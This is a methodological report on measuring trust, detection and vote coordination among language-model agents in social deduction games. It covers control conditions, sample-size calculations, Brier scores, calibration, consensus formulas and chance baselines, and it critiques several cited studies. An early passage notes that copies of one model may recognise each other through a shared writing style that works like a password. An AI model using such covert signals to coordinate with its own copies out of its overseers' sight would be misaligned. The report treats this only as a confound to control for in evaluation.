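Self-play, in which one model controls every player, is the easiest arrangement to run, but the copies may understand each other through shared habits, as in the Hanabi experiments. Cross-play in AmongUs-X and on Clocktower Radio changes only the opponents, so a model's allies are still copies of itself.

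Using one model per side could also reveal who belongs to which team, because all the good players might write in one recognisable style and the adversaries in another. The style could then work like the password in the theory. An evaluator can guard against this by having a single rewriter rephrase every statement, or by mixing models on both sides. A mixed good team is also needed to test whether a model can work with allies that reason differently. For example, the tested model could take one good seat while the same set of other models fills the remaining seats in every game.

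Scripted players follow the same rules whichever model they meet, which makes comparisons cleaner. Bauer's scripted players keep a reputation score from −5 to 5 for every other player and update it based on actions, such as the policies a player enacts. A language model writes their messages. Because the score depends on actions, a tested agent has little chance of winning these players over by argument, which makes them a poor test of coordination through talk. Scripted players are also easy to exploit. A version of Llama trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model won 97% of its games as Hitler against them, while experienced people playing one another won 54.5% in that role.

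### Control conditions

A control condition with a certified ally can help separate distrust from a general weakness at cooperating. Before the game starts, the program sends two good players, A and B, a true message that the other is good, and nobody else learns this. Some versions of Werewolf include such a pair, called the Masons. By comparing the good team's results in these games with its results in ordinary ones, the evaluator can estimate how much it hurts the team when A and B can't verify each other. This design is a proposal and doesn't come from a published study.

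Both conditions should use the same written rules, which allow for a certified pair but don't guarantee one. The other players then have identical prompts in both conditions, and A can mention the pair without appearing to break the rules. An adversary can also falsely claim to be in a certified pair, as in Werewolf.

Certification gives A and B a trusted partner, but it also shortens their lists of suspects. In a seven-player game with two werewolves, a villager who knows nothing has a 2 in 6 chance of picking a werewolf at random, and a villager who knows that one player is good has a 2 in 5 chance. Part of any gain may come from the shorter list. A second control would tell A that B is good and tell C that D is good, without telling B or D anything. Each informed player can then rule out one suspect, but no two players know that they can rely on each other. If the mutual pair does better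 than the informed players in this control, the advantage probably comes from mutual trust.

Another comparison is between games with and without an added go-between whom everyone knows to be good. Carminati and colleagues show that a good team that plays perfectly gains nothing from the go-between when players have private channels and the adversaries are a coordinated minority, because the players can replace the go-between with a cryptographic protocol. If language models do gain from one under these conditions, the gain reflects their own limitations. It cannot come from a shorter list of suspects, since the go-between is an extra participant and reveals nothing about anyone else's role. The result doesn't carry over to games with public talk only, where a go-between with private lines to the players might help even a perfect team.

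The last control tells every good player everyone's role. Agents that still split their votes cannot be doing so out of distrust, so they must have trouble with planning or with the rules. This condition also shows how much the good team loses when roles are hidden, which Carminati and colleagues express as the value with known teams divided by the value with hidden ones. If the good team would always win with known teams, this ratio is at most the number of possible teams, which is 10 for five players with two adversaries. In five-player Avalon without special roles, the ratio is only about 3.3, because the value falls from 100% to 30%.

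Suppose a good team wins 50% of ordinary games, 60% with a certified pair and 90% when it knows all the roles. Hiding the roles then lowers its win rate by 40 percentage points, and certifying one pair recovers 10 of them. The team still loses 10% of games even when it knows every role.

### How many games

Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% takes more games than many studies run. Suppose the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting it and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no real difference. The number of independent games needed in each condition, or arm, is roughly

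(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 384.

1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for a two-sided 5% significance level and 80% power. A slightly different standard formula gives 388, so about 390 games per arm is a sensible plan. Detecting a rise of only five points would take about four times as many.

In self-play, Mirakhor ran 30 games per configuration for each open-weight model and 15 for each closed one. With 15 games, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. Results pooled across all the models are much more precise than those for any single model in a single configuration.

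Using identical role assignments in both arms can reduce the number of games. For each game in the ordinary arm, the evaluator plays one in the certified arm with the same roles, seats, names and speaking order. Some assignments favour the good team in either arm, and comparing matched games removes this source of variation. If the correlation between matched results is *r*, the number of pairs needed is roughly

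(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.49 − 0.49*r*) / 0.1².

With a correlation of 0.3, this comes to about 270 pairs instead of 384. The correlation may be much lower, because one different remark on the first day can make two paired games unfold differently. A pilot run can estimate it. The analysis must also account for the pairing, for example by using McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs in which one arm won and the other lost.

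Saved games allow closer matching because Bauer's program can reload a game at any point and continue it with different agents or strategies. An evaluator could continue a saved game twice from its second day, telling A and B about each other in only one continuation. The two continuations would share the same history up to that point. But ten continuations of one saved game are not ten independent games, so the evaluator still needs many different starting points.

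## Scoring trust between allies

An evaluator can measure both parts of trust by asking agents what they believe about one another and by watching what they do when they would lose something by being wrong.

### Asking agents what they believe

Mirakhor collected beliefs from 21 models in 8,718 games of AmongUs-X. Of these, 1,920 were self-play and 6,798 were cross-play, in which each pair of models also played with the sides swapped.

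The program questions every living agent twice per meeting, first as soon as someone calls the meeting and again after the last round of discussion, just before the vote. Only the discussion happens in between, so a change in an agent's answers shows how the discussion changed the agent's beliefs.

The agent writes down the probability that each other living player is an impostor, and how likely it is to vote for each player or skip the vote. The impostor probabilities don't have to add up to 1, since a game can have two impostors. But if the agent knows that two impostors are alive, these probabilities should add up to 2, so their sum is a quick test of whether the agent has understood the question.

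For the 11 open-weight models, Mirakhor also measured beliefs in a way that depends less on what the agent chooses to write. A language model generates text by assigning a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The program asks whether a given player is the impostor and reads the probabilities of "yes" and "no" in their various spellings. The belief is then

P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)).

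The providers of the ten closed models don't return these probabilities. The method also needs a separate question about every player, which roughly doubles the computation at each checkpoint. The question "Is j the Impostor?" implies that there is only one, but half of the game configurations had two. Asking whether the player is *an* impostor would be safer.

Written answers and token probabilities usually identified the same main suspect, but the written answers clustered at 0 and 1, while the token probabilities fell more often between 0.2 and 0.5. Comparisons between open and closed models should therefore use written answers for both.

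Asking an agent for trust scores can also change how it plays. An agent that has just written 0.7 next to a player's name may defend that number in the discussion because it wrote it down. To avoid this, the evaluator can question a copy of the agent's context and keep the exchange out of the agent's memory.

### The Brier score and the base-rate forecast

The *Brier score* compares an agent's stated probabilities with the truth. For *m* other players, with *b* for the stated probability that a player is an adversary and *y* equal to 1 if they are and 0 if they aren't, it is

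*B* = [(*b*₁ − *y*₁)² + … + (*b*ₘ − *y*ₘ)²] / *m*.

Lower scores are better. If an agent believes *p* but reports *r*, its expected score for that player is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)², which is smallest when *r* equals *p*, so an agent does best in expectation by reporting what it believes.

Suppose a good player in a seven-player game has four allies and two adversaries. The player estimates each other player's probability of being an adversary, giving the allies 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 and the adversaries 0.5 and 0.3. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.04, 0.36 and 0.04 for the allies and 0.25 and 0.49 for the adversaries. They add up to 1.19, so the score is 1.19 / 6, or about 0.198.

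The player's score of 0.198 means little without a comparison. Someone who knows only that two of the six others are adversaries would give each of them a probability of one third. This *base-rate forecast* scores 0.222, so the player in the example did slightly better. The ratio of the two scores is easier to interpret. Here it is 0.198 / 0.222, or about 0.89, which means the player removed about 11% of the base-rate error.

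Mirakhor reports 1 − *B* as "detection skill" and concludes from the self-play results that detection is solved. The table compares the reported averages for the 21 models with the score a base-rate forecast would get. The base-rate figures were calculated for this report from the numbers of players and are not Mirakhor's results.

| Crewmates and impostors | Reported skill | Base rate, everyone alive | Base rate, one crewmate dead |
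|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | 0.871 | 0.813 | 0.778 |
| 5 and 1 | 0.883 | 0.840 | 0.813 |
| 4 and 2 | 0.749 | 0.760 | 0.750 |
| 5 and 2 | 0.776 | 0.778 | 0.760 |

With one impostor, the crewmates clearly knew something about who it was. Their error was 27% to 31% lower than the base-rate error, even by the stricter comparison, with everyone alive. With two impostors, they did about as well as someone who knew only the number of impostors.

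Mirakhor attributes the crewmates' lower win rate when a second impostor joins to the impostors covering for each other, on the grounds that detection skill falls only modestly. But measured against the base rate, the crewmates lose nearly all of their advantage, so worse detection may be part of the reason they lose more often.

The comparison is rough for several reasons:

- The reported figures average over meetings with different numbers of survivors. If the crewmates have already ejected one of two impostors and know it, the base-rate forecast becomes easier and earns more.
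- Mirakhor's formula divides by the number of other players in the game, and may or may not count the dead. If it counts them, and agents know that the dead were crewmates, the base-rate forecast earns 0.80 in both two-impostor games after one death. The reported figures would then look worse.
- The table does not name the checkpoint. If the figures include beliefs from before the discussion, skill at the time of the vote may be higher.
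- The Brier score punishes overconfidence heavily. Suppose a crewmate facing three allies and two impostors names two suspects with certainty and is right about one. Half of the crewmate's suspicions are correct, compared with 40% for a random pick, but the detection skill is only 0.6.

Averages also hide differences between models. If the four configurations are weighted equally, the base-rate forecast scores about 0.80 with everyone alive and 0.78 after one death. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest score, 0.857, and Llama-3.2-3B had the lowest, 0.761. These differences seem meaningful, since models with better detection scores also won more often as crewmates, with a correlation of 0.81 across 20 models in cross-play.

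Crewmates' Brier score was 0.190 against impostors from their own model family and 0.192 against impostors from other families, so familiarity with their own family's style gave them no noticeable advantage.

### Why good calibration is not enough

An agent is *calibrated* if, among all the players it considers 30% likely to be adversaries, about 30% are. Mirakhor measured this by sorting beliefs into 15 equal-width ranges and comparing the average belief in each with the actual share of impostors. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap, weighted by the number of beliefs in each range.

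The base-rate forecast gives each of the six other players a one-third probability of being an adversary. It is perfectly calibrated, since one third of them are adversaries, but it is useless for choosing whom to trust because it gives allies and adversaries the same probability.

Another agent might make 600 judgements over 100 such games. In 200 of them, it gives the player a 0.6 probability of being an adversary, and 120 of those players are adversaries. In the other 400, it gives a probability of 0.2, and 80 are adversaries. This agent is also perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.187 instead of 0.222 because it sorts the players into a more suspicious group and a less suspicious one. Calibration error is zero for both agents, so it cannot show which one can tell allies from adversaries.

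Mirakhor reports very low errors in cross-play, 0.009 for written answers and 0.012 for token probabilities, and concludes that the written answers faithfully express what the agents believe. The table of results for each model is hard to reconcile with the rules of the game. Impostors make up 2% to 6% of the judged players in the table, although they make up 20% to 40% of the players at the start of a game. The table lists about 4.2 million judgements from 6,798 games, or more than 600 per game, while a meeting of all seven players in the largest game yields at most 30 judgements by crewmates. The table's Brier scores, 0.012 to 0.033, are also far below the 0.190 given in the text.

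The count probably includes something other than ordinary judgements about living players. When 98% of the correct answers are "no", an agent that called everyone innocent would have a calibration error of only 0.02, so the low cross-play errors are weak evidence that the agents were well calibrated.

In self-play, Mirakhor's chart shows much larger errors, 0.106 for written answers and 0.273 for token probabilities. For single models, the token error ranged from 0.22 to 0.42. Mirakhor attributes this to small samples of up to 9,000 judgements per model. But 9,000 judgements would give about 600 for each of the 15 ranges, so chance would move a range by only about two percentage points. The token method may be badly calibrated in this setting. Evaluators should check it against the known roles in pilot games before using it.

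### Four things to report separately

A single Brier score combines several aspects of trust that can change independently. We can use the six probabilities from the worked example to separate two of them.

**Level** is how trusting a player is overall. The player's suspicions add up to 1.9, but there are two adversaries, so the player is very slightly too trusting. Someone who added 0.2 to each of the six figures would rank the others in the same order, and so tell allies from adversaries just as well, but would be much too suspicious. Their Brier score would be 0.232, worse than the base rate.

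The neutral level of suspicion changes as players leave the game. In the seven-player game, a suspicion of 0.33 is neutral at the start. After two good players die, two of a surviving good player's four companions are adversaries, so the neutral level is 0.5 and a suspicion of 0.33 indicates trust. The evaluator should therefore compare each suspicion with the current base rate.

**Discrimination** is how well a player's suspicions separate allies from adversaries. One way to measure it is to pair every adversary with every ally and count how often the player suspects the adversary more. The example has eight pairs, and the player gets six right, or 75%. Random suspicions would get half right on average, and so does the base-rate forecast if ties count as half. Neither the overall level of suspicion nor overconfidence affects this measure, so it would show whether crewmates in AmongUs-X's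 two-impostor games tended to suspect impostors more than each other, despite their poor Brier scores.

Two allies can rely on each other only if each trusts the other, so the evaluator should count the pairs in which both players rate the other as less likely to be evil than the base rate. This count can't be worked out from the average rate of trust. Four good players form six pairs, which gives 12 opportunities for one player to trust another. If they do so in eight of the 12, the average is two thirds, but anywhere from two to four pairs may trust each other.

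A player may also hold back because they doubt that an ally trusts *them*. The evaluator can measure this doubt by asking A how suspicious B is of A, then check whether it is accurate by comparing the answer with what B said in private.

**Time to form** is how long good players take to trust an ally. It can be measured as the first checkpoint after which suspicion of that ally stays below the base rate. Often the game ends or one of the two players dies before this happens. Leaving those pairs out would make trust appear to form faster than it does. Survival analysis can include them because it is designed for data in which some waiting times are cut short. Two checkpoints per meeting give only coarse timing. To find out which remark changed a player's suspicion, an evaluator can ask the player after every message, as Foaster did.

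An agent's beliefs can change a lot during a discussion without becoming more accurate. Mirakhor measures how far an agent's suspicions shift during a meeting and writes that stronger detectors revise theirs more decisively. In the self-play results, however, models with more stable beliefs were slightly better detectors, with a correlation of 0.35. The evaluator should compare Brier scores before and after each discussion to find out whether it helped.

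### When an informed ally tells the truth

The measures so far apply to the player who must decide whom to trust. A seer or detective must instead win the trust of others. In *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, Costa and Vicente (2025) reduced this problem to a very small game called Mini-Mafia.

The game has one mafioso, one detective and two villagers. On the only night, the mafioso always kills a villager and the detective always investigates the mafioso. The three survivors talk in public for two rounds and then vote without seeing each other's choices. The mafioso and the detective usually accuse each other, so the remaining villager's vote usually decides the game.

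Ten models played 14,000 games, and the town won 64.6% of them. The results depended heavily on which model played the villager. Costa and Vicente report that the villager's detection accuracy was 85.7% for Grok 3 Mini and 50.6% for Claude Sonnet 4, which is about what random voting would give. The gap is somewhat smaller in the win counts they list, where the town won 418 of 500 games (83.6%) with Grok 3 Mini as the villager and 272 of 500 (54.4%) with Claude Sonnet 4.

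Unless a truthful player has spoken, the town's win rate doesn't show how often that player is believed. Llama 3.1 8B never revealed its role in 69.9% of its games as detective, so losses in those games can't be used to measure the villager's trust. GPT-5 Mini revealed its role in the first round 99.8% of the time, so its games give a much better estimate of trust. Costa and Vicente paired it with other models for 100 games each, with the other model playing both the villager and the mafioso. The town won 95 games when that model was Grok 3 Mini, 69 with DeepSeek V3.1 and 59 with Mistral 7B.

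Even these figures depend on the mafioso as well as the villager, since a clumsy liar makes the detective easier to believe. Costa and Vicente separate the roles with a formula. If *P* is the mafia's chance of winning, then

log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *v* × (*m* − *d*),

where *m* is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, *d* is the detective's skill at disclosing and *v* is the villager's sensitivity to the difference. When *v* is zero, the villager votes at random. The formula predicted win rates well for combinations of models that had not been used to fit it, though every combination had the same model in at least two of the three seats.

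A villager who doubts the detective may be reasonable. The villager's prompt describes ordinary Mafia, in which the detective may have died and may have investigated anyone, and doesn't mention that the night's events are fixed. Suppose a detective who has found the mafioso always says so, and a mafioso makes the same claim falsely one time in ten. A villager who knew the night was fixed should believe the first such claim with 91% confidence. Under ordinary rules, with random targets at night, that confidence should be 63%, because the detective would often have nothing to report. Evaluators who simplify a game should either tell the players or judge them by the rules they were given.

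Speaking order and player names also affected the results. The town won 71.7% of games in which the detective spoke last, about seven percentage points more than overall. Players named Bob won 2.2 points more often than players named Diana, whatever their role. Both effects can be mistaken for differences in trust unless the program shuffles seats and names. Costa and Vicente randomised the speaking order.

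One game shows why votes should be compared with what players say. Diana, the detective, announced that Bob was the mafioso. Alice, a villager run by Claude Sonnet 4, questioned Diana and then said she was leaning toward believing her. But Alice voted against Diana, who was eliminated. An evaluator who scored only Alice's words would have counted her as trusting her ally.

### Paying to check a partner

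Checking a partner's work can reveal distrust if the checker has to give something up to do it. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) builds a cooperative game on this idea. Four agents must enter a four-part password to escape a room. Each agent knows the solution to one arithmetic puzzle, which gives one part. For the other parts, it sees only which agents have endorsed an answer, not the answer itself.

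In each round, an agent can pass, pay one of its four coins to see and solve another agent's puzzle, or volunteer to enter the password. A correct password frees all survivors, who keep their remaining coins, but a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the program eliminates someone at random.

The tested model plays three of the agents. The fourth, D, follows a script that determines when it gives a wrong answer. To separate trust from general caution, Chen compares each model with a version that keeps no memory between games. If the version with memory checks less after working with reliable partners, Chen treats the reduction as trust.

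| Model | Checks per game, no memory | Checks per game, D always reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 |

The first four models reduced their checks by about 60% to 85%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed. The result for GPT-5.4-mini is uncertain because Chen's main text calls the drop significant but the statistical appendix does not. Each model played only five series of games with a reliable D.

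Most of the total drop of 2.38 checks per game came from copies of GPT-5.1 checking each other less often. Checks of D fell only from about 0.20 per game without memory to 0.06 with it, estimated by multiplying GPT-5.1's checks by the share aimed at D. The other copies may have earned trust too, but the agents may also have learned a routine that ended games sooner and left fewer rounds for checking. Counting checks per opportunity would help to distinguish these explanations.

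The games in which D failed give better evidence of trust in a particular partner. After a single wrong answer from D in the first game, GPT-5.1 aimed 47.5% of its checks at D, up from 7.1% without memory, and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed 27.5%, up from 3.0%. The two Claude models kept spreading their checks over the whole team. Sonnet reacted more strongly when failures came close together, aiming 57% of its checks at D when D failed in the first two games but 24% when the two failures were four games apart.

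If an agent is acting sensibly, its decision not to check also limits how likely it can think another player is to be wrong. Suppose an agent with four coins is about to volunteer and is unsure only about D's answer. If it checks, it keeps three coins for certain. If it doesn't, it keeps four coins with probability 1 − *b*, where *b* is the chance it gives to D being wrong. Skipping the check is better only when *b* is below 25%. An evaluator could narrow down the agent's belief further by changing the price of a check.

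More checking did not make the agents safer. In the games where D sometimes failed, 44% of agents run by Gemini 2.5 Flash survived, compared with 84% for GPT-5.1, and 99% of Flash's deaths occurred because nobody volunteered. These results depend on a rule that makes waiting deadly, so they don't show that suspicion is harmful in general.

The Escape Room also has no hidden enemy. D can be wrong but isn't working against the team, so the game tests trust in a partner's competence, not in their loyalty. The measure is harder to interpret in a hidden-role game, where few checks can mean either strong trust or strong suspicion. A check is most useful when the player is undecided, so a good player has little reason to check either a trusted ally or someone they are sure is an adversary. The evaluator needs the player's stated belief to tell trust from suspicion.

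### Choosing partners by reputation

In Avalon, choosing someone for a quest is an act of trust, because one adversary on the team can make the quest fail. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) had GPT-5.1 agents play 188 games, including a series of 50 in which the same five agents remembered earlier games. After each game, the program revealed all the roles, and the agents wrote notes about one another.

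Ellawela counted words such as "trustworthy" and "reliable" in the notes from the first 20 games. Alice and Diana had the most, with 76 and 63, and Bob and Eve had the fewest, with 42 and 29. In games 21 to 50, Alice and Diana, the players with good reputations, got 150 places on approved teams, 46% more than the 103 that Bob and Eve got. The difference was 38% after excluding cases in which leaders chose themselves.

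The program drew new roles at random for every game, so Alice was no more likely than Eve to be good in game 21. For an ordinary good player, each of the other four had a 50% chance of being an adversary, whatever had happened in earlier games. The agents evidently acted as though reputation mattered, but trusting Alice more based only on her past roles was unjustified. Some of them pointed this out. In game 35, Bob warned that "anchoring off past games can be a trap".

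Reputation could still be useful if it helped agents read a player's current behaviour. In their notes, the agents called Alice "straightforward" 28 times after games in which she was good and once after a game in which she was evil. If she did behave differently on the two sides, experienced partners could learn to recognise the difference. But the agents wrote these notes after learning her role, so they may have fitted the description to it.

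The 46% may also have other causes. Alice and Diana may by chance have been good more often in the later games, and leaders could have chosen them for what they did in those games. Adversaries also lead quests, and their choices don't measure trust between allies. One series with five agents is also too little data to estimate how much the result would vary. A better analysis would use only the choices of ordinary good leaders and compare well-regarded and poorly regarded players who were on the same side in a given game. It would also report how often those leaders chose a good partner, which would happen half the time by chance.

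### Weighing stated beliefs against costly acts

Stated beliefs measure how well an agent tells allies from opponents better than actions that put something at stake. An evaluator can collect a belief for every pair of players at every checkpoint and score it against the true roles. Actions with something at stake are much rarer and usually depend on more than trust. An Avalon leader may put a suspect on the team because nobody else would get enough votes, and an agent may refuse to check a partner because it wants to save its coins.

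An agent risks nothing by stating a belief, and the belief may have little to do with what the agent does next. An agent that has learned to fill in forms with confident numbers can report 0 suspicion of an ally and still refuse to rely on them. We therefore need to look at the agent's actions to see whether it is willing to take a risk, which is the second part of trust.

The most informative design records an agent's stated beliefs and its choices at the same moment. Before each decision that exposes a good player to risk, such as choosing a quest partner or confiding in someone, the program asks a copy of the agent for its beliefs about the other players. The evaluator can then test whether agents choose the players they say they suspect least. If they do, the stated figures are probably a fair guide to the beliefs behind their choices.

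When an agent's suspicion scores don't match its actions, the direction of the mismatch helps identify the cause. An agent that gives an ally a suspicion of 0.05 but won't confide in them may be avoiding the risk of a mistake or following a tip in its prompt. The evaluator can test these explanations by reducing the penalty for a mistake or removing the tip. An agent that gives an ally a suspicion of 0.6 and chooses them anyway may have had no better option, so the evaluator should also record which other players it could have chosen.

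## Scoring coordination in votes

Good players who trust the right allies still have to vote together, and many studies measure how well they do this by the good team's win rate.

### What a win rate mixes together

A win rate depends heavily on the set-up. In Mirakhor's self-play results, crewmates in AmongUs-X won 92% to 94% of games against one impostor but only 46% or 65% against two. The side a model plays can also matter more than which model it is. In cross-play, 37 pairs of models played each other with the sides assigned both ways, and in 26 of those pairs the crew came out ahead whichever model played it.

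Small changes to the rules also affect the village's win rate. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform where models compete in chess, poker and Werewolf. The Werewolf game has two werewolves, a seer, a doctor and four villagers. To balance it, the team had Gemini 3 Pro Preview play all eight seats in 500 games under each of four sets of rules. The village won 73.4% of games under the standard rules, which favoured a simple strategy in which the seer reveals their role at once and the doctor protects them every night. The village won 56.7% under the rules the team adopted.

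The village's win rate fell most, from 72.4% to 60.6%, when the rules for tied votes changed from a random elimination to no elimination. The speaking and voting order changed at the same time, so the tie rule may not be the whole cause. But if it was, the village won less often because split votes hurt it more, even though its members coordinated no worse.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues use about 31,500 games to estimate what each model contributes in each role, rather than ranking models by raw win rate, which mixes a model's skill with the luck of which role it drew. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning made negative contributions as seer, which suggests they had trouble sharing private information without attracting suspicion. These ratings come from wins and losses, so an evaluator would have to read the logs to find out whether the seers stayed silent or the villagers refused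 to believe them.

Agents' errors can also distort a ranking. In the final stage of the *MINDGAMES* competition, 50.3% of the 882 games of Secret Mafia contained at least one error, usually an invalid move. An agent could climb the ranking just by surviving other agents' errors. Evaluators should report how many games contained errors and check whether excluding those games changes the ranking.

Mirakhor compared models' ratings with measures of their behaviour to test which behaviours wins reflect. The simplest rating is the log-odds of a model's win rate as the crew. In cross-play, this rating had a correlation of 0.83 with *consensus*, which measures how far crewmates intend to vote for the same target, and 0.81 with detection skill. Mirakhor concludes that crews win by recognising impostors and voting as a bloc.

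The evidence is weaker when the rating accounts for opponents' strength. With Bradley-Terry ratings, the correlations fell to 0.44 for detection and 0.43 for consensus. With TrueSkill, a rating system that updates after every game, they were 0.48 and 0.52. For a correlation of 0.44 across 20 models, the 95% interval runs from about zero to 0.74.

One possible reason for the drop is that each model met only a few of the others. Twenty models form 190 pairs, but only 37 played. A crew that happened to face clumsy impostors would win more often, recognise them more easily and agree more readily, so all three figures would rise even if the crew was no better than any other.

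Detection and consensus are also hard to separate. Five crewmates who each recognise the impostor will vote alike even if they ignore one another. This is more likely in cross-play, where the crewmates are copies of one model. To test whether discussion aligned the votes, an evaluator should measure how much agreement increased between the checkpoints before and after it.

### How far the good players agree

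Consensus in AmongUs-X comes from the voting intentions that crewmates state at each checkpoint. Let *V*(*x*) be the average probability the crew gives to option *x*, which is either a living player or Skip. The *entropy* of these averages,

*H* = −Σ *V*(*x*) log *V*(*x*),

is zero when everything goes to one option, and it grows as the vote spreads out. If *k* options receive any share at all,

consensus = 1 − *H* / log *k*.

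Suppose five good players and two adversaries are alive. If all five good players choose the same target, consensus is 1. If four choose one target and the fifth chooses another, *H* is 0.72 in base-2 logarithms and log *k* is 1, so consensus is 0.28. If the vote divides evenly between two targets, consensus is 0. Five players can divide evenly only if they state probabilities instead of casting whole votes, for example when two favour X, two favour Y and the fifth is undecided between them.

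An even two-way split gets the lowest score, 0, because the formula normalizes by the number of targets the players named. Five players who all name different targets also score 0, though they agree much less. The table compares this formula with two alternatives. One divides by the logarithm of the total number of options, which is eight (seven living players and Skip), and the other is the share of pairs of good players who chose the same target. The last column shows whether the two adversaries could change the result by voting together.

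| Votes of the five good players | Consensus, options named | Consensus, all eight options | Pairs that agree | Can two adversaries change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | No |
| 4–1 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 60% | No |
| 3–2 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 40% | Yes |
| 3–1–1 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 30% | They can force a tie |
| 2–1–1–1 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 10% | Yes |
| 1–1–1–1–1 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0% | Yes |

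Mirakhor's formula gives a 2–1–1–1 vote a slightly higher score than a 3–2 vote, even though fewer pairs of voters agree. The share of agreeing pairs avoids this problem and is easier to explain. An evaluator can report it with the last column, because agreement among good players matters most when their bloc is large enough to outvote the adversaries.

Scoring stated probabilities causes two further problems. If the crew divides its vote evenly between two targets, consensus is 0. If it instead gives 47% to each of the two targets and 1% to each of the other six options, consensus rises to 0.53, because *k* has risen from two to eight. And because the formula averages the intentions first, five players who are all undecided between X and Y get the same score as a crew firmly split between them. Scoring the votes players cast avoids both problems.

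None of these measures depends on who the target is. Five good players who all vote against an innocent player have a consensus of 1, as do five who all skip.

### Covering the map and matching claims

AmongUs-X has another measure of coordination that doesn't use votes. For each pair of crewmates, it takes the average walking distance between the rooms one of them visited and the rooms the other visited. It also takes the number of rooms both players mention in discussion, divided by the number that at least one of them mentions. With δ for the average distance over all pairs, *Z* for the average overlap and *D* for the longest distance on the map, the score is

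√(δ/*D* × *Z*).

The score is meant to reward crewmates for spreading out, which covers more of the map, and for making matching claims, which lets them vouch for each other. But these two aims conflict for honest players. Two crewmates who spend the game in separate rooms and truthfully say so have no claims in common, so they score 0. Two who stay together in one room also score 0, because the distance between them is zero. A pair can reach a perfect score only if they were always at opposite ends of the map and claimed the same rooms, so at least one of them must have said something false.

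The overlap also doesn't account for time. If two crewmates pass through the same room at different times, their claims match, but neither can confirm where the other was.

The link with winning is also unclear, because it depends on the rating system. Using the simplest rating, crews that spread out more or had more matching claims tended to do worse, with correlations of −0.22 and −0.42. The correlations were −0.58 and −0.72 with Bradley-Terry ratings, and +0.20 and +0.05 with TrueSkill. A more useful measure would count how often a crewmate who could confirm an ally's true alibi did so. An evaluator could find these cases in the game log, which shows who was in the same room at the same time.

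### Random elimination as a baseline

To judge whether the good players agreed on the right target, an evaluator needs to know how often a random elimination would remove an adversary. If *n* players are alive and *m* of them are adversaries, that probability is *m*/*n*.

Migdał (2010), in *A mathematical model of the Mafia game*, calculated how a whole game without special roles would go if every daytime elimination were random. Let *w*(*n*, *m*) be the mafia's chance of winning at the start of a day. The vote removes one player and the mafia kills one citizen at night, so

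*w*(*n*, *m*) = (*n* − *m*)/*n* × *w*(*n* − 2, *m*) + *m*/*n* × *w*(*n* − 2, *m* − 1).

The mafia loses when *m* is zero and wins when it outnumbers the citizens. With two mafia members among eight players, it wins 54.7% of games.

Random elimination is a good baseline because the citizens can always achieve it while they are in the majority, and the mafia can prevent them from doing better by behaving exactly as citizens would. To eliminate a player at random, everyone names a number, the total determines a player, and all the citizens vote for that player. Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008), in *Mafia*, use the same argument to show that random elimination is the citizens' best strategy in a game without detectives.

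This argument assumes that nothing in a player's behaviour reveals their side. Language models often reveal their side, so a village can beat the baseline. A village that falls below the baseline would have done better to ignore the discussion and draw lots.

The baseline for winning depends on the number of players. With one mafia member in a group of four, random elimination gives the mafia a 37.5% chance of winning. Adding five citizens raises that chance to 40.6%. This is because the last vote involves one citizen and one mafia member when the number of players is even, but two citizens and one mafia member when it is odd, which makes a wrong choice more likely. Evaluators should therefore recalculate the baseline for each group size they compare, and also when the game has a doctor, lets players skip the vote, or ends when the two sides are equal in number.

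Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Communication Shapes Collective Inference in Self-Adapting LLM Societies*, turn the comparison with chance into a score called the *tilt*, θ. If *q* is the probability that the group's elimination hits an adversary, then

logit(*q*) = logit(*m*/*n*) + θ,

where logit(*q*) is the natural logarithm of the odds, *q*/(1 − *q*). The tilt is zero if the group does no better or worse than chance, positive if it hits adversaries more often, and negative if it hits them less often.

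With 3 adversaries among 16 players, chance gives a hit rate of 19%, or odds of 3 to 13. A tilt of 0.6 multiplies the odds by about 1.8, which raises the hit rate to 30%. Later in the game, when one adversary is left among four players, the same tilt raises the hit rate from 25% to 38%. Using the tilt, one score can combine eliminations from different days and group sizes.

The evaluator estimates the tilt by finding the value of θ at which the expected number of hits equals the actual number. If 100 first-day votes among 16 players with 3 adversaries produce 30 hits, the estimated tilt is 0.62, with a 95% margin of error of about ±0.43. With only a few dozen votes, the margin would be wider, so the evaluator could detect only a large effect.

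The same tilt affects the outcome more in a larger group because there are more votes. When the tilt is near zero, raising it by 0.1 adds about 5 percentage points to the town's win rate with 3 mafia members among 16 players, and about 8 points with 7 among 100.

Adversaries vote too, so the tilt reflects their choices as well as those of the good players. To judge the good players alone, an evaluator should also calculate the share of their votes that went to adversaries. The chance rate is *m*/(*n* − 1), assuming that players don't vote for themselves.

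### Talking at once, talking in turn and silence

Huang and Xiao used the tilt to study when talk helps a group find its adversaries. They analysed 7,416 games of Mafia with 8 to 100 players. Almost all the players were Claude Haiku 4.5 with extended thinking off. The games had no special roles, except in one variant with a detective.

Each day, every living player made one public statement of at most 80 words, and then all voted simultaneously. A random draw settled ties. The program then revealed the eliminated player's side and who had voted for whom.

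The study compared three ways of organising the talk:

- In *broadcast* games, all players wrote their statements before reading anyone else's.
- In *turn-taking* games, they spoke one after another around a circle, starting from a random seat, and could read what others had already said that day.
- In *silent* games, they made no statements and had only the deaths and the voting record to go on.

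Most of the comparisons between protocols used games with identical role assignments.

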